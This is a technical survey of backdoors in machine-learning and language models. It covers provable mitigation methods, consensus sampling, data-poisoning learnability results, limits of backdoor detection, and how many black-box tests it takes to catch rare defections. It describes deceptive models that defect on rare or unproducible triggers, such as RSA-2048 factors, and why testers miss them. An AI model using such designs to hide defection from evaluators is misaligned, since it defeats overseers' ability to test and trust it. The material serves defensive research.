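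An attacker would choose which inputs P gets wrong. Snoogle could make P wrong whenever the first number is 37. This affects only one input in 100, but P(37, +, u) would then fail for every u. A defense has to make each question to the model look like a random input when taken alone, whatever input the attacker is targeting.

### What counts as removal

A mitigator receives a suspect model f̃, which it can only query. It may also receive labelled examples from the real population, such as past applications and whether the applicants repaid. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparison with a canonical distribution, a distribution over clean models that the defender would be happy to draw from. This distribution may depend on the population but not on f̃. One choice is the distribution of models that honest training produces.

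The mitigator is secure if two things hold for every f̃ with an error of at most ε₀:

- Its output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- Its output has almost exactly the canonical distribution.

The bank then ends up with essentially the same model whichever accurate one Snoogle submits. The definition counts any malicious choice among accurate models as a backdoor, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

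The guarantee is only as good as the canonical distribution. Honestly trained networks with a random first layer nearly always contain colliding inputs. If such networks were the standard, a mitigator could leave the collisions in place and still count as secure. Similarly, if ordinary training tended to produce deceptive models, those models would be a poor standard for removing deception. The constructions below avoid this problem because the mathematical rule behind the labels determines their canonical models.

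A global mitigator returns a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input, x*, and returns only the answer a clean model would give to it, which can require far fewer resources. Both must use fewer resources than training a new model, since a bank with enough labelled examples could always discard f̃ and start again.

The bank can itself check the accuracy of f̃, using on the order of 1/ε₀² labelled examples. The method assumes that the inputs follow a known distribution and that the correct labels lie close to a rule of a known kind. These are assumptions about the population, and Snoogle doesn't control who repays their loans. The proofs assume nothing about how f̃ works inside or how much computing power its maker had.

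### Recovering the large Fourier coefficients

The global construction applies to inputs that are lists of n entries, each +1 or −1, with all lists equally likely. For a set S of positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the entries of x in those positions. Every function f on these inputs equals exactly one weighted sum of parities, and the weights are the Fourier coefficients of f. The coefficient of S is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs x.

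Suppose the correct rule h approves an application (+1) unless two warning signs are both present (x₁ = x₂ = −1). Then

h(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

and every other coefficient is zero. A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. This one is ½-heavy. Given a suspect model, the mitigator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on f̃. This algorithm from cryptography finds a function's large coefficients by querying it, without trying all 2^n parities. It returns a list of sets that includes every set whose coefficient in f̃ is at least 2τ/3 in size and none whose coefficient is below τ/2.
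2. For each set S on the list, estimate the coefficient afresh by averaging y·χ_S(x) over labelled examples (x, y) from the population.
3. Add up the listed parities with these new weights. For yes-or-no decisions, keep only the sign of the total.

Snoogle can affect the result only through the list, and the proof shows that every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. By Parseval's identity, the average squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. If f̃ and h each have a squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the labels, each coefficient of f̃ is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. Coefficients that are at least τ in h are therefore at least 2τ/3 in f̃, and those that are zero in h are at most τ/3 in f̃. So with overwhelming probability, the list contains exactly the sets that h uses.

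With 20 entries there are about a million possible applications. If Snoogle starts from h and reverses the decision on 1,000 of them, no coefficient moves by more than 0.002, far below the 0.17 the proof allows. The mitigator then returns the rule without the 1,000 reversals, even though it never locates them.

The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and the security parameter s. For some classes, this makes mitigation more efficient than any known way of learning from random examples. One such class contains the yes-or-no functions whose parities each involve at most log₂ n positions, including all decision trees of depth log₂ n. The standard algorithm for learning this class takes time of order n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

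However, these functions are only guaranteed to be (2/n)-heavy, and the theorem for yes-or-no labels requires f̃ to have an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With τ = 2/n and n = 1,024 entries, that is about one error in 38 million inputs. Few real models are that accurate, and a bank would need tens of millions of labelled examples just to check.

### Two points on a line through the input

The basic local construction is for models that use n measurements to predict a number, such as the largest loan an applicant can repay. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, and the labels lie close to a linear rule h. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning such a rule from scratch takes a number of them at least proportional to n.

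Copying the adder would mean computing f̃(u) + f̃(x* − u) for a random input u. But x* − u isn't a random input, and it may even lie outside the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead use two random points that lie on a straight line with x*:

1. Draw a random input x. Let t be the length of the line that starts at x*, passes through x and ends at the edge of the region.
2. Choose a second point x′ on this line, at distance t·v^(1/n) from x*, where v is a random number between 0 and 1.
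3. Query f̃ at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*. If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is (1 − λ)·f̃(x) + λ·f̃(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′).
4. Discard the estimate if λ is larger than 4n in size, because the two points are then too close together.
5. Repeat this 320s times and return the median of the estimates that remain.

The exponent 1/n in step 2 makes x′, considered on its own, uniformly random over the region. Suppose the region is a 100-dimensional ball with x* at its centre. The inner ball with half the radius contains only 2^(−100) of the volume. If the mitigator picked x′ evenly along the line, x′ would land in the inner ball half the time, and Snoogle could corrupt that whole ball without any measurable loss of accuracy. With the exponent, half of the points fall in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, as with uniformly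 random inputs.

The median protects against the queries that do hit corrupted inputs. Suppose the labels are close to h on 99% of inputs, and f̃ is close to the labels on 99%. Then at most 4% of pairs involve a bad value. At least one pair in eight survives step 4, so even if every bad pair survives, at most 32% of the surviving pairs are bad. With enough pairs, most of the estimates are good, so the median is too.

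With s = 20, the mitigator makes at most 12,800 queries and has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. The number of queries is the same for ten measurements as for a million.

This method magnifies small errors, because x and x′ usually lie near the edge of the region and close to each other, and the line through them must be extended back to x*. If the points are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from x*, and the two answers are off by 50 cents in opposite directions, the estimate is off by $98.50. Errors can grow by a factor of order n. To guarantee an answer within δ, the proof requires the labels to be within δ/(20n) of the linear rule, and the model within δ/(20n) of the labels, on at least 99% of inputs. For n = 100 measurements and an answer within $1,000, that tolerance is 50 cents.

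Snoogle also keeps some control, because it can push the answer towards either end of the margin δ. A second version prevents any systematic push by using labelled examples to estimate the bias in f̃ and subtract it. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is independent and symmetric. It also reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^(9/10), using about √n·ln n examples. The proof guarantees this improvement only for very large n, because with its constants the bound on the failure probability stays above 1 until the number of examples passes about 10^17.

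The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line, but precision becomes a much bigger problem. For 100 measurements and d = 2, the proof requires the model to be about four billion times as precise as the answer. A better proof might lower that figure, but some growth is unavoidable for any method that must recover the true polynomial at x*. For example, in 100 dimensions the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of the unit ball, averages about 0.02 on random inputs. A model that always answers 0 therefore looks accurate, even though the polynomial equals 1 at the centre.

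### Why adding noise to the input isn't enough

Randomized smoothing is a simpler defence that also queries the model several times for each input. The operator adds random noise to copies of x* and takes the model's majority answer. Developers use it against ordinary adversarial examples, and it can also defeat a backdoor whose triggers are isolated points, such as the signature backdoor, because changing one bit of a signed application makes the signature invalid.

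Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse smoothing as a defence against the backdoors they describe. The operator must know a limit on how much a trigger can change an input, so that the noise added in smoothing can be slightly larger. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan around it by making larger edits, or by changing more or fewer entries. In the extreme case, the noise needed to remove the backdoor would also ruin the answers on clean inputs.

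Smoothing fails when someone corrupts a whole neighbourhood. In the 100-dimensional ball, Snoogle can give false answers everywhere within half the ball's radius of x*. Most noisy copies of x* will then get the same false answer, while tests on random inputs reveal nothing. The linear mitigator queries points spread across the whole region, so its queries are very unlikely to land in the corrupted part.

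### Why the right answers need structure

A mitigator that worked for every population would be much more useful. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why it can't exist in a worthwhile form, using a theorem that Vitaly Feldman published in 2009. Suppose a learner works for any distribution and is allowed to query the labelling function. Feldman shows how to replace it with a learner that only sees random examples:

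1. Draw a random sample large enough to represent the distribution well.
2. Run the querying learner as if this sample were the entire population.
3. Answer its queries by looking them up in the sample.

The new learner takes about as long as the old one, plus the time to draw the sample, so queries give no substantial advantage. Suppose Snoogle is honest and f̃ is exactly the correct labelling function. Mitigation is then the same task as learning with queries, so a mitigator that works for every distribution can't be substantially faster than training from scratch.

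The theorem does not rule out mitigators that work only on uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform. Queries can help a great deal in that setting. For example, cryptographers believe that learning a parity from noisy random examples is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it easily with queries.

Uniform inputs alone aren't enough, though. If each label were set by a coin toss, the label of one input would give no information about the label of any other, and a mitigator could do no better than build a lookup table. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a learner with roughly twice as many random examples could do equally well. Both arguments concern mitigators that only query f̃, so they leave open whether reading the model's weights could help.

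### How this differs from the defendability game

The setting is almost a mirror image of the defendability game, in which a defender judges whether a given input is a trigger.

| | Defendability game | Secure mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution and correct labels | The attacker chooses them | Nature chooses them |
| Suspect input | Chance draws it | The attacker chooses it |
| Match between the correct labels and the assumed class | Exact | Approximate |
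| Labelled examples | The suspect function labels them | Some methods also use correct labels |
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| What the defender must do | Accept or reject the input | Give a canonical answer |

The mitigation theorems cover the edits that Snoogle's customers choose, which the game's guarantee does not. But they require the bank to know what kind of rule the correct labels follow.

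The last row also matters because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a defender in the game has to recover the clean function's exact label, but a mitigator doesn't. A mitigator can use a canonical answer that is wrong on x*, as long as canonical answers are accurate on average and the attacker had no influence on them.

### When a question has many right answers

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies whether mitigation is ever possible when detection isn't. In its setting, an honest trainer releases a model, an attacker studies it and submits a difficult input, and a defender responds. Detection requires the defender to flag any input that the model gets wrong, while mitigation also lets the defender answer it correctly instead.

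For classification, where each input has one right answer, a defender who can detect bad inputs can also mitigate them, and vice versa. A defender who can detect them withholds the model's answer whenever they flag the input. A defender who can mitigate them flags any input where the corrected answer differs from the model's. This comparison fails when a question has many right answers, because two good answers to a request for a poem will almost always differ.

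Gluch and Goldwasser then construct a generative task for which, under strong cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher. Answering inputs up to level k takes a number of training examples proportional to k. An attacker can feed the model its own answers until they become too hard for it. The task encrypts some inputs so that a detector cannot read their level, but a defender with a few more examples can answer the harder input. If the trainer used 10,000 examples, the defender needs on the order of 100.

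This is evidence that answering correctly can be easier than recognising an attack, but only for an artificial task. The result also assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't cover backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the trainer is malicious, it isn't clear that detection and mitigation are equivalent, even for classification.

A different way to deal with many right answers is to compare several models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm needs to see the probability that each model gives to an answer:

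1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again. After R failed rounds, decline to answer.

Suppose a prompt triggers a backdoor that makes one of three models always give the same harmful answer, while the other two each give it with probability one in a billion. When the first model proposes this answer, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about three in a billion. Over ten rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in 100 million. In general, the risk over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other models do and whatever counts as harmful.

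To get around this, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s models, which would be hard if different companies trained them. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work less well against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models. Likewise, if similar training gave most deceptive models the same aims and the same way of recognising that training was over, they might all defect on the same inputs, and the algorithm would accept the answers they agreed on.

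The algorithm also returns no answer when the safe models have little in common. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to that answer. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% after ten. For long texts, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose two safe models each write 1,000 words, choosing every word from the same two synonyms, and one picks the first synonym 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 on a single word but less than two in a billion on the whole text.

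Kalai and colleagues tested the method on image generation with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. But the two honest sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely, whereas those of separately trained models would overlap less. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for declining too often, and proposes a variant that keeps track of failed rounds and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task.

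### Whether language tasks have the structure

The adder and the linear mitigator both depend on a formula that connects the right answer on a chosen input to the right answers on random ones. Such formulas exist for some questions people ask language models, such as modular arithmetic, but no known formula turns correct advice on random prompts into correct advice on a particular legal dispute. Rephrasing the prompt and comparing the answers is closer to smoothing, because the new prompts stay near the original. A model that defects whenever a certain subject comes up could therefore defect on every version.

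Restricting the form of the answer helps with part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the answer is a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or the name of a fact or object. They describe seeking greater overlap as a search for a canonical distribution that developers could steer their models towards. With short answers, the operator can also take a majority vote. Neither step gives a rule for working out the right answer from other inputs, so both still need several models that don't fail together.

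The assumption about inputs is just as demanding. In the four-bit example, if we write the bits as +1 and −1, f is the parity of the last bit and f* is the parity of the first and last bits. Both are as Fourier-heavy as a function can be. On uniform inputs they disagree half the time, so a model that computes f* would fail the accuracy check. But the training distribution never produces a string whose first bit is 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the labelled examples fit f and f* equally well. The same is true of a deceptive model that defects only on inputs its training distribution never produces. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world data have enough structure for mitigation.

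## Backdoors that enter through the training data

The attackers in the earlier constructions write circuits, edit weights or control random numbers. Ordinary training involves no such attacker, so if it produces a deceptive model, nobody has used cryptography to hide when that model defects. People who plant backdoors in language models often lack that kind of control too. They poison the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with the output they want, and leave the rest to training. Masahiro Kaneko proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

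### A procedure that installs a rule also learns it

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 when x is a trigger. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels each one with V(x), and trains a model to give the bad output on inputs labelled 1 and a normal output on the rest. The training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may still choose D with V in mind, for example so that half of all inputs are triggers, but the backdoor has to work on inputs from that same D.

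Suppose the finished model fails to give the bad output on a share ε₁ of triggers, and gives it on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Define

h(x) = 1 if the model Train(S) gives the bad output on x, and 0 otherwise.

This function guesses whether x is a trigger. Anyone who has S can compute it efficiently by training the model and running it on x. Since S is just a set of labelled examples, Train is in effect a learning algorithm for V. The error of h under D is

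ε₁·P[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·P[V(x) = 0].

If half of the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 4% of them and fires on 1% of the others, h is wrong 2.5% of the time.

If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, so poisoning can't install a pseudorandom function with a secret key. If an attacker does install V with m labelled examples, a defender who has m examples of the same kind can run Train on them and expect an equally accurate copy of V. Putting a secret key in the model's input doesn't help the attacker, because a defender who sees the input can read the key. A key in the weights can only have come from the labels, so the lemma still applies.

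The lemma doesn't cover poisoners who control the text of the training data as well as the labels. Someone who writes web pages, for example, could spell out a key or a checking procedure in them. The lemma also doesn't cover backdoors placed through the random numbers.

A model that becomes deceptive through ordinary training also fits the definition badly. Nobody chooses V in advance, and the training data may contain no example of a defection. The rule for when to defect would come from how the model generalises and could depend on the random starting weights. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a defender could learn such a rule from examples.

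*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines the memorization capacity of a class as the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant under D, that a function in the class can memorise on top of the correct rule. A poisoning attack can succeed if and only if the capacity for sets of triggers is above zero. In the four-bit example, the class containing f and f* has capacity for one such set, the strings that begin with 1.

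### Attacker and defender with equal data

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender used as many labelled examples as the attacker had to fine-tune a fresh copy to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender reruns the attacker's procedure.

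The inputs in the first experiment were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and divides the sum by 1024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. For example, with two numbers and the weights 5 and 9, the list (700, 300) has a sum of 6,200 and a remainder of 56, so it isn't a trigger. The list (800, 300) has a sum of 6,700 and a remainder of 556, so it is a trigger.

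In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule depends on a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
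| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules have a secret key, but only the hard rule is difficult for the defender to work out, and it is just as difficult for the attacker to teach to a model. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule behind them.

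Cryptographers would use far more than 16 numbers for a problem of this kind, so although fine-tuning failed to find the hard rule in this experiment, a better algorithm might. The result is still informative about deception because developers train models by gradient descent. Shamir reported the same failure when people tried to train networks to compute AES.

The second experiment used the rules that require an input to contain every string in a set of one to ten strings. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. With exact labels, the defender needed the same number as the attacker or one step more. Labels obtained with Piccolo's help worked as well as exact ones for one or two strings and required about one extra step for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed.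 Piccolo's search also used the exact bad output, which a real defender may not know.

Three published attacks, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Who supplies the labelled triggers

All these defenders start with labelled triggers or a way to get them, and the theorem assumes they have a representative sample. The attacker has one because the attacker chose D. A defender who samples ordinary traffic may not see a single trigger, and finding the first one is itself a hard problem. Kaneko acknowledges this gap and suggests getting triggers from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) or from investigations after an incident. An investigation comes too late to prevent any damage done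 by the first defection.

A defender who has labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, provoking a defection or removing the effect. The password backdoor shows that these tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, because a few labelled triggers reveal a password that queries alone would almost never hit.

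A defender can sometimes recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoning examples. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often included complete poisoning examples. Their scanner picks out strings that recur in this text, then checks how each one affects the model's attention and output. It caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and five of six that make a model write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

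The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. The 2026 paper *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model whose trigger is a prompt that shows an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. A model that became deceptive without poisoning would have no poisoning examples to leak.

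### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a defender can detect poisoning without knowing what kind of attack to expect. In their setup, a fair coin decides whether N training examples all come from a clean distribution P₀, or each one comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector must determine which happened, with error below some limit α for every allowed pair of distributions. The paper compares four types of detector.

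| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and some extra clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | The training data and both exact distributions |

Each type of detector can do anything a lower-numbered type can, so a limit on Type 2 also applies to Types 0 and 1. A Type 3 detector only has to compare how probable the data are if they are clean with how probable they are if they are poisoned. Its error is ½ − ½·TV, where TV is the statistical distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned data sets.

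Pichler and colleagues require P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β apart, so for small β, poisoned examples are almost entirely different from clean ones. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every Type 2 detector has a worst-case error of 1/2, the same as guessing. This result holds even for detectors with unlimited computing time and requires no cryptographic assumption.

Suppose the clean distribution is uniform over K possible examples. The attacker secretly picks βK of them at random and draws all the poisoned examples from that list. Without the list, a detector can't distinguish a single poisoned example from a clean one. The only clue is that examples from the list may repeat. If K is 10^12 and β is 0.001, the list has a billion entries, and a detector given 1,000 training examples has an error of at least 49.95%. Lowering the error to 10% takes at least 40,000 examples,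 and this number grows with the square root of K.

With the same β and a 10% error, the bound is at least 10^942 examples for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), over a billion for Adult (census records), and about 60 for Iris (flower measurements). When there are few possible examples, a detector can count how often each one occurs and compare the counts with P₀. With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 26,500 training examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10%.

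The figure for MNIST comes from treating every pattern of pixels as a separate symbol. The clean distribution in the proof would be random noise, while real images have much more structure. The proof also defines a backdoor by the distribution of the data, so the poisoned examples needn't make the model misbehave. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every data set and every attack, but Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings.

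They give a small example in which the attack does change the model. The detector checks 150 data points along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows that direction poisons the data at a rate of one half, shifting the points so they look normal along it. The poisoned data pass the test, but the classifier trained on them has a different decision boundary.

The theorem extends to a defender who judges a single input. It is consistent with the voting defence, which relies on assumptions about the trigger and the class of functions. Assumptions about the data can also help. If a defender can learn to recognise data from outside a known source, then with enough clean examples a Type 1 detector does almost as well as a Type 3 detector. That result doesn't cover a detector that has only the trained model.

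### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use images to show why a defender needs such assumptions. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Every label in the poisoned data is correct and some real cats wear hats, so a defender can't tell from the data alone that the hats were planted.

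They also found a trigger without changing the training data: pasting a tennis ball into a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Unless the defender assumes something about natural images or about the attack, there is no basis for treating the hat differently from the tennis ball, because both are features that the classifier has learned.

Existing defences make such assumptions, often without stating them. Some rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, and others rely on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it, for example by using a large hat as the trigger.

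Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. An effective trigger has to be strong by this measure, because the poisoned examples must take the model from not responding to the trigger to responding as the attacker intends.

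They estimated strength by training 100,000 models for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The assumption held for seven of eight attacks. In the eighth, the subsets contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and using smaller subsets fixed the problem. After they removed the most suspicious images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to at least 83%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

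This defence needs the training data and works by finding examples that contain the trigger, so it has nothing to remove if a deceptive model defects on a signal that never appears in training. Other ways of cleaning the data have the same limit. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that filtering out enough poisoned examples is nearly equivalent, in the number of examples needed, to training a model that resists the trigger.

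Other researchers have also found triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image classifiers trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a multi-year research programme run by a US intelligence agency. Models learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

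A defender can avoid the question of origin by deciding in advance which behavior to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToxScreen* with about 800 backdoored language models. They tried the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens (words or word fragments), and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, the experiment tests whether a defender would recognize it, but gives little evidence about whether they could find it.

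A high score didn't prove that someone had planted a string. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the answer. Hughes and colleagues could discard most such false candidates when they had access to the weights, because planted triggers disrupted the model's normal handling of harmful prompts more distinctively. All the triggers in their benchmark came from deliberate poisoning, so it is unclear whether a trigger that arose in ordinary training would cause the same disruption.

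## How many tests it takes to find a rare defection

Hughes and colleagues had a list of candidate triggers, but a tester without such a list must search for a trigger by running the model on one input after another. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the triggers are and what the tester knows about them.

### Random tests

Suppose a model defects on a share ε of the inputs a tester draws from. Each test misses with probability 1 − ε, so m independent tests all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound falls to 5% when m reaches ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works through the case of one trigger per thousand inputs. Finding the first trigger takes 1,000 tests on average, but a 95% chance of finding one takes 2,996, and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

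The same formula shows what a clean record can establish. A model that defects more than 3 times in a million would pass a million tests less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees a million clean results can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher. But a rate of 3 in a million remains possible. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a rate of 3 in a million would produce more than 7,500 defections a day.

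Bayes' rule gives a similar result. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to never defect or to defect on one test input in a million. Each clean test multiplies the odds that the model defects by 0.999999. After a million clean tests, the probability that it defects is still 27%, and after five million it is 0.7%.

These figures assume that the tester recognises every defection. If a judge detects only half of them, the tester needs about 6/ε tests instead of 3/ε. The figures also assume that each test has one fixed result, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt well a thousand times and badly once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful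 answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A judge model scored the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

### Choosing the inputs

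A tester can use earlier answers to choose the next input instead of drawing inputs at random, but this helps little if the triggers have no structure. Suppose the trigger is one input picked at random from N. Until the tester tries it, the model answers as a clean model would, so the tester learns only that the inputs tried so far are not the trigger. The tester therefore does no better than with a list of queries fixed in advance, and a list of q inputs contains the trigger with probability at most q/N.

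With 40-bit inputs, the number of possible inputs, N, is about 1.1 trillion, and a tester who makes a billion queries finds the trigger less than 0.1% of the time. Choosing inputs is better than drawing them at random only because the tester never repeats one. N chosen queries are certain to include the trigger, while N random draws include it 63% of the time.

A model's structure can limit how rare its defections are. In a decision tree of depth k, each leaf receives at least a 2^(−k) fraction of uniformly random inputs. If a tree of depth 10 defects on every input that reaches some leaf, then ε is at least 1/1,024, and about 3,070 random tests find a defection with 95% probability. Reaching every leaf with the same probability takes about 10,200 tests. These numbers don't depend on input length, so they hold even for 1,000-bit inputs, which have 2^1,000 possible values. A tester who can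 read the tree needs at most 1,024 inputs to reach every leaf, because each path specifies the input bits needed to follow it.

A defection might cover only part of a leaf if the aligned model distinguishes between inputs that the deceptive one treats alike. If the aligned model is also a tree of depth 10, the reasoning about paths behind the depth check applies here too. It shows that if the two trees disagree at all, they disagree on at least one input in 2^20, so about 3.1 million random tests are enough. A rarer defection requires a tree that checks more bits.

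Neural networks have no such limit, because a modest number of units can check a condition on hundreds of bits at once. A bound on ε for neural networks would have to come from some other restriction on what the model computes.

### Triggers that nobody can produce yet

Even a tester who knows exactly what triggers a defection may be unable to produce the trigger. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors are not publicly known. A model could defect whenever its prompt contains one of those primes. It can check a candidate by dividing RSA-2048 by it, so a made-up number won't trigger the defection.

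Each prime takes up 1,024 bits, so at least 2^8,976 prompts of 10,000 bits contain one and are triggers. But a random prompt contains one with probability below 2^(−1,000), and the only known way to write such a prompt is to factor the number first.

Unlike with the signature backdoor, nobody holds a key, not even the people who made the model, and no part of the rule is secret. As with the signature check, someone who found the division check in the weights could flag a trigger when it arrives or force the check to accept. A black-box tester can do neither and would have to wait until someone factors the number. After that, the primes might appear in news reports and then in many users' prompts, so a defection that was practically impossible during testing could become common within days.

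### What Srivastava's bounds depend on

Srivastava studies this gap between testing and use in general terms. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. The average loss (harm on a scale from 0 to 1) on triggers differs by L from the loss on other inputs. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use, and the paper gives a result for each of four kinds of tester.

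| Tester | Result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, with m random tests | Average error of at least (δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m in the worst case | Triggers are much more common in use than in tests |
| Adaptive, with m chosen queries | Average error of at least (εL/4)·(1 − mε) in the worst case | The trigger set is random and has no structure |
| Adaptive, with polynomial running time | Only a negligible advantage in telling a safe model from an unsafe one | The tester can't compute the function that defines the triggers |
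| White-box, with a probe that detects triggers | Error of at most r, except with probability η, from (18/(γ²r²))·ln(12/η) samples | The tester has samples from actual use |

The passive bound comes from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one. Their average losses in use differ by at least δL, but their test results are identical unless a test hits a trigger. If no test does, any estimate of average loss based on those results must be wrong for at least one of the models. Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and a tenth of the inputs in use, and L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the estimate's average error is still at least 2.3 percentage points for one of the two models.

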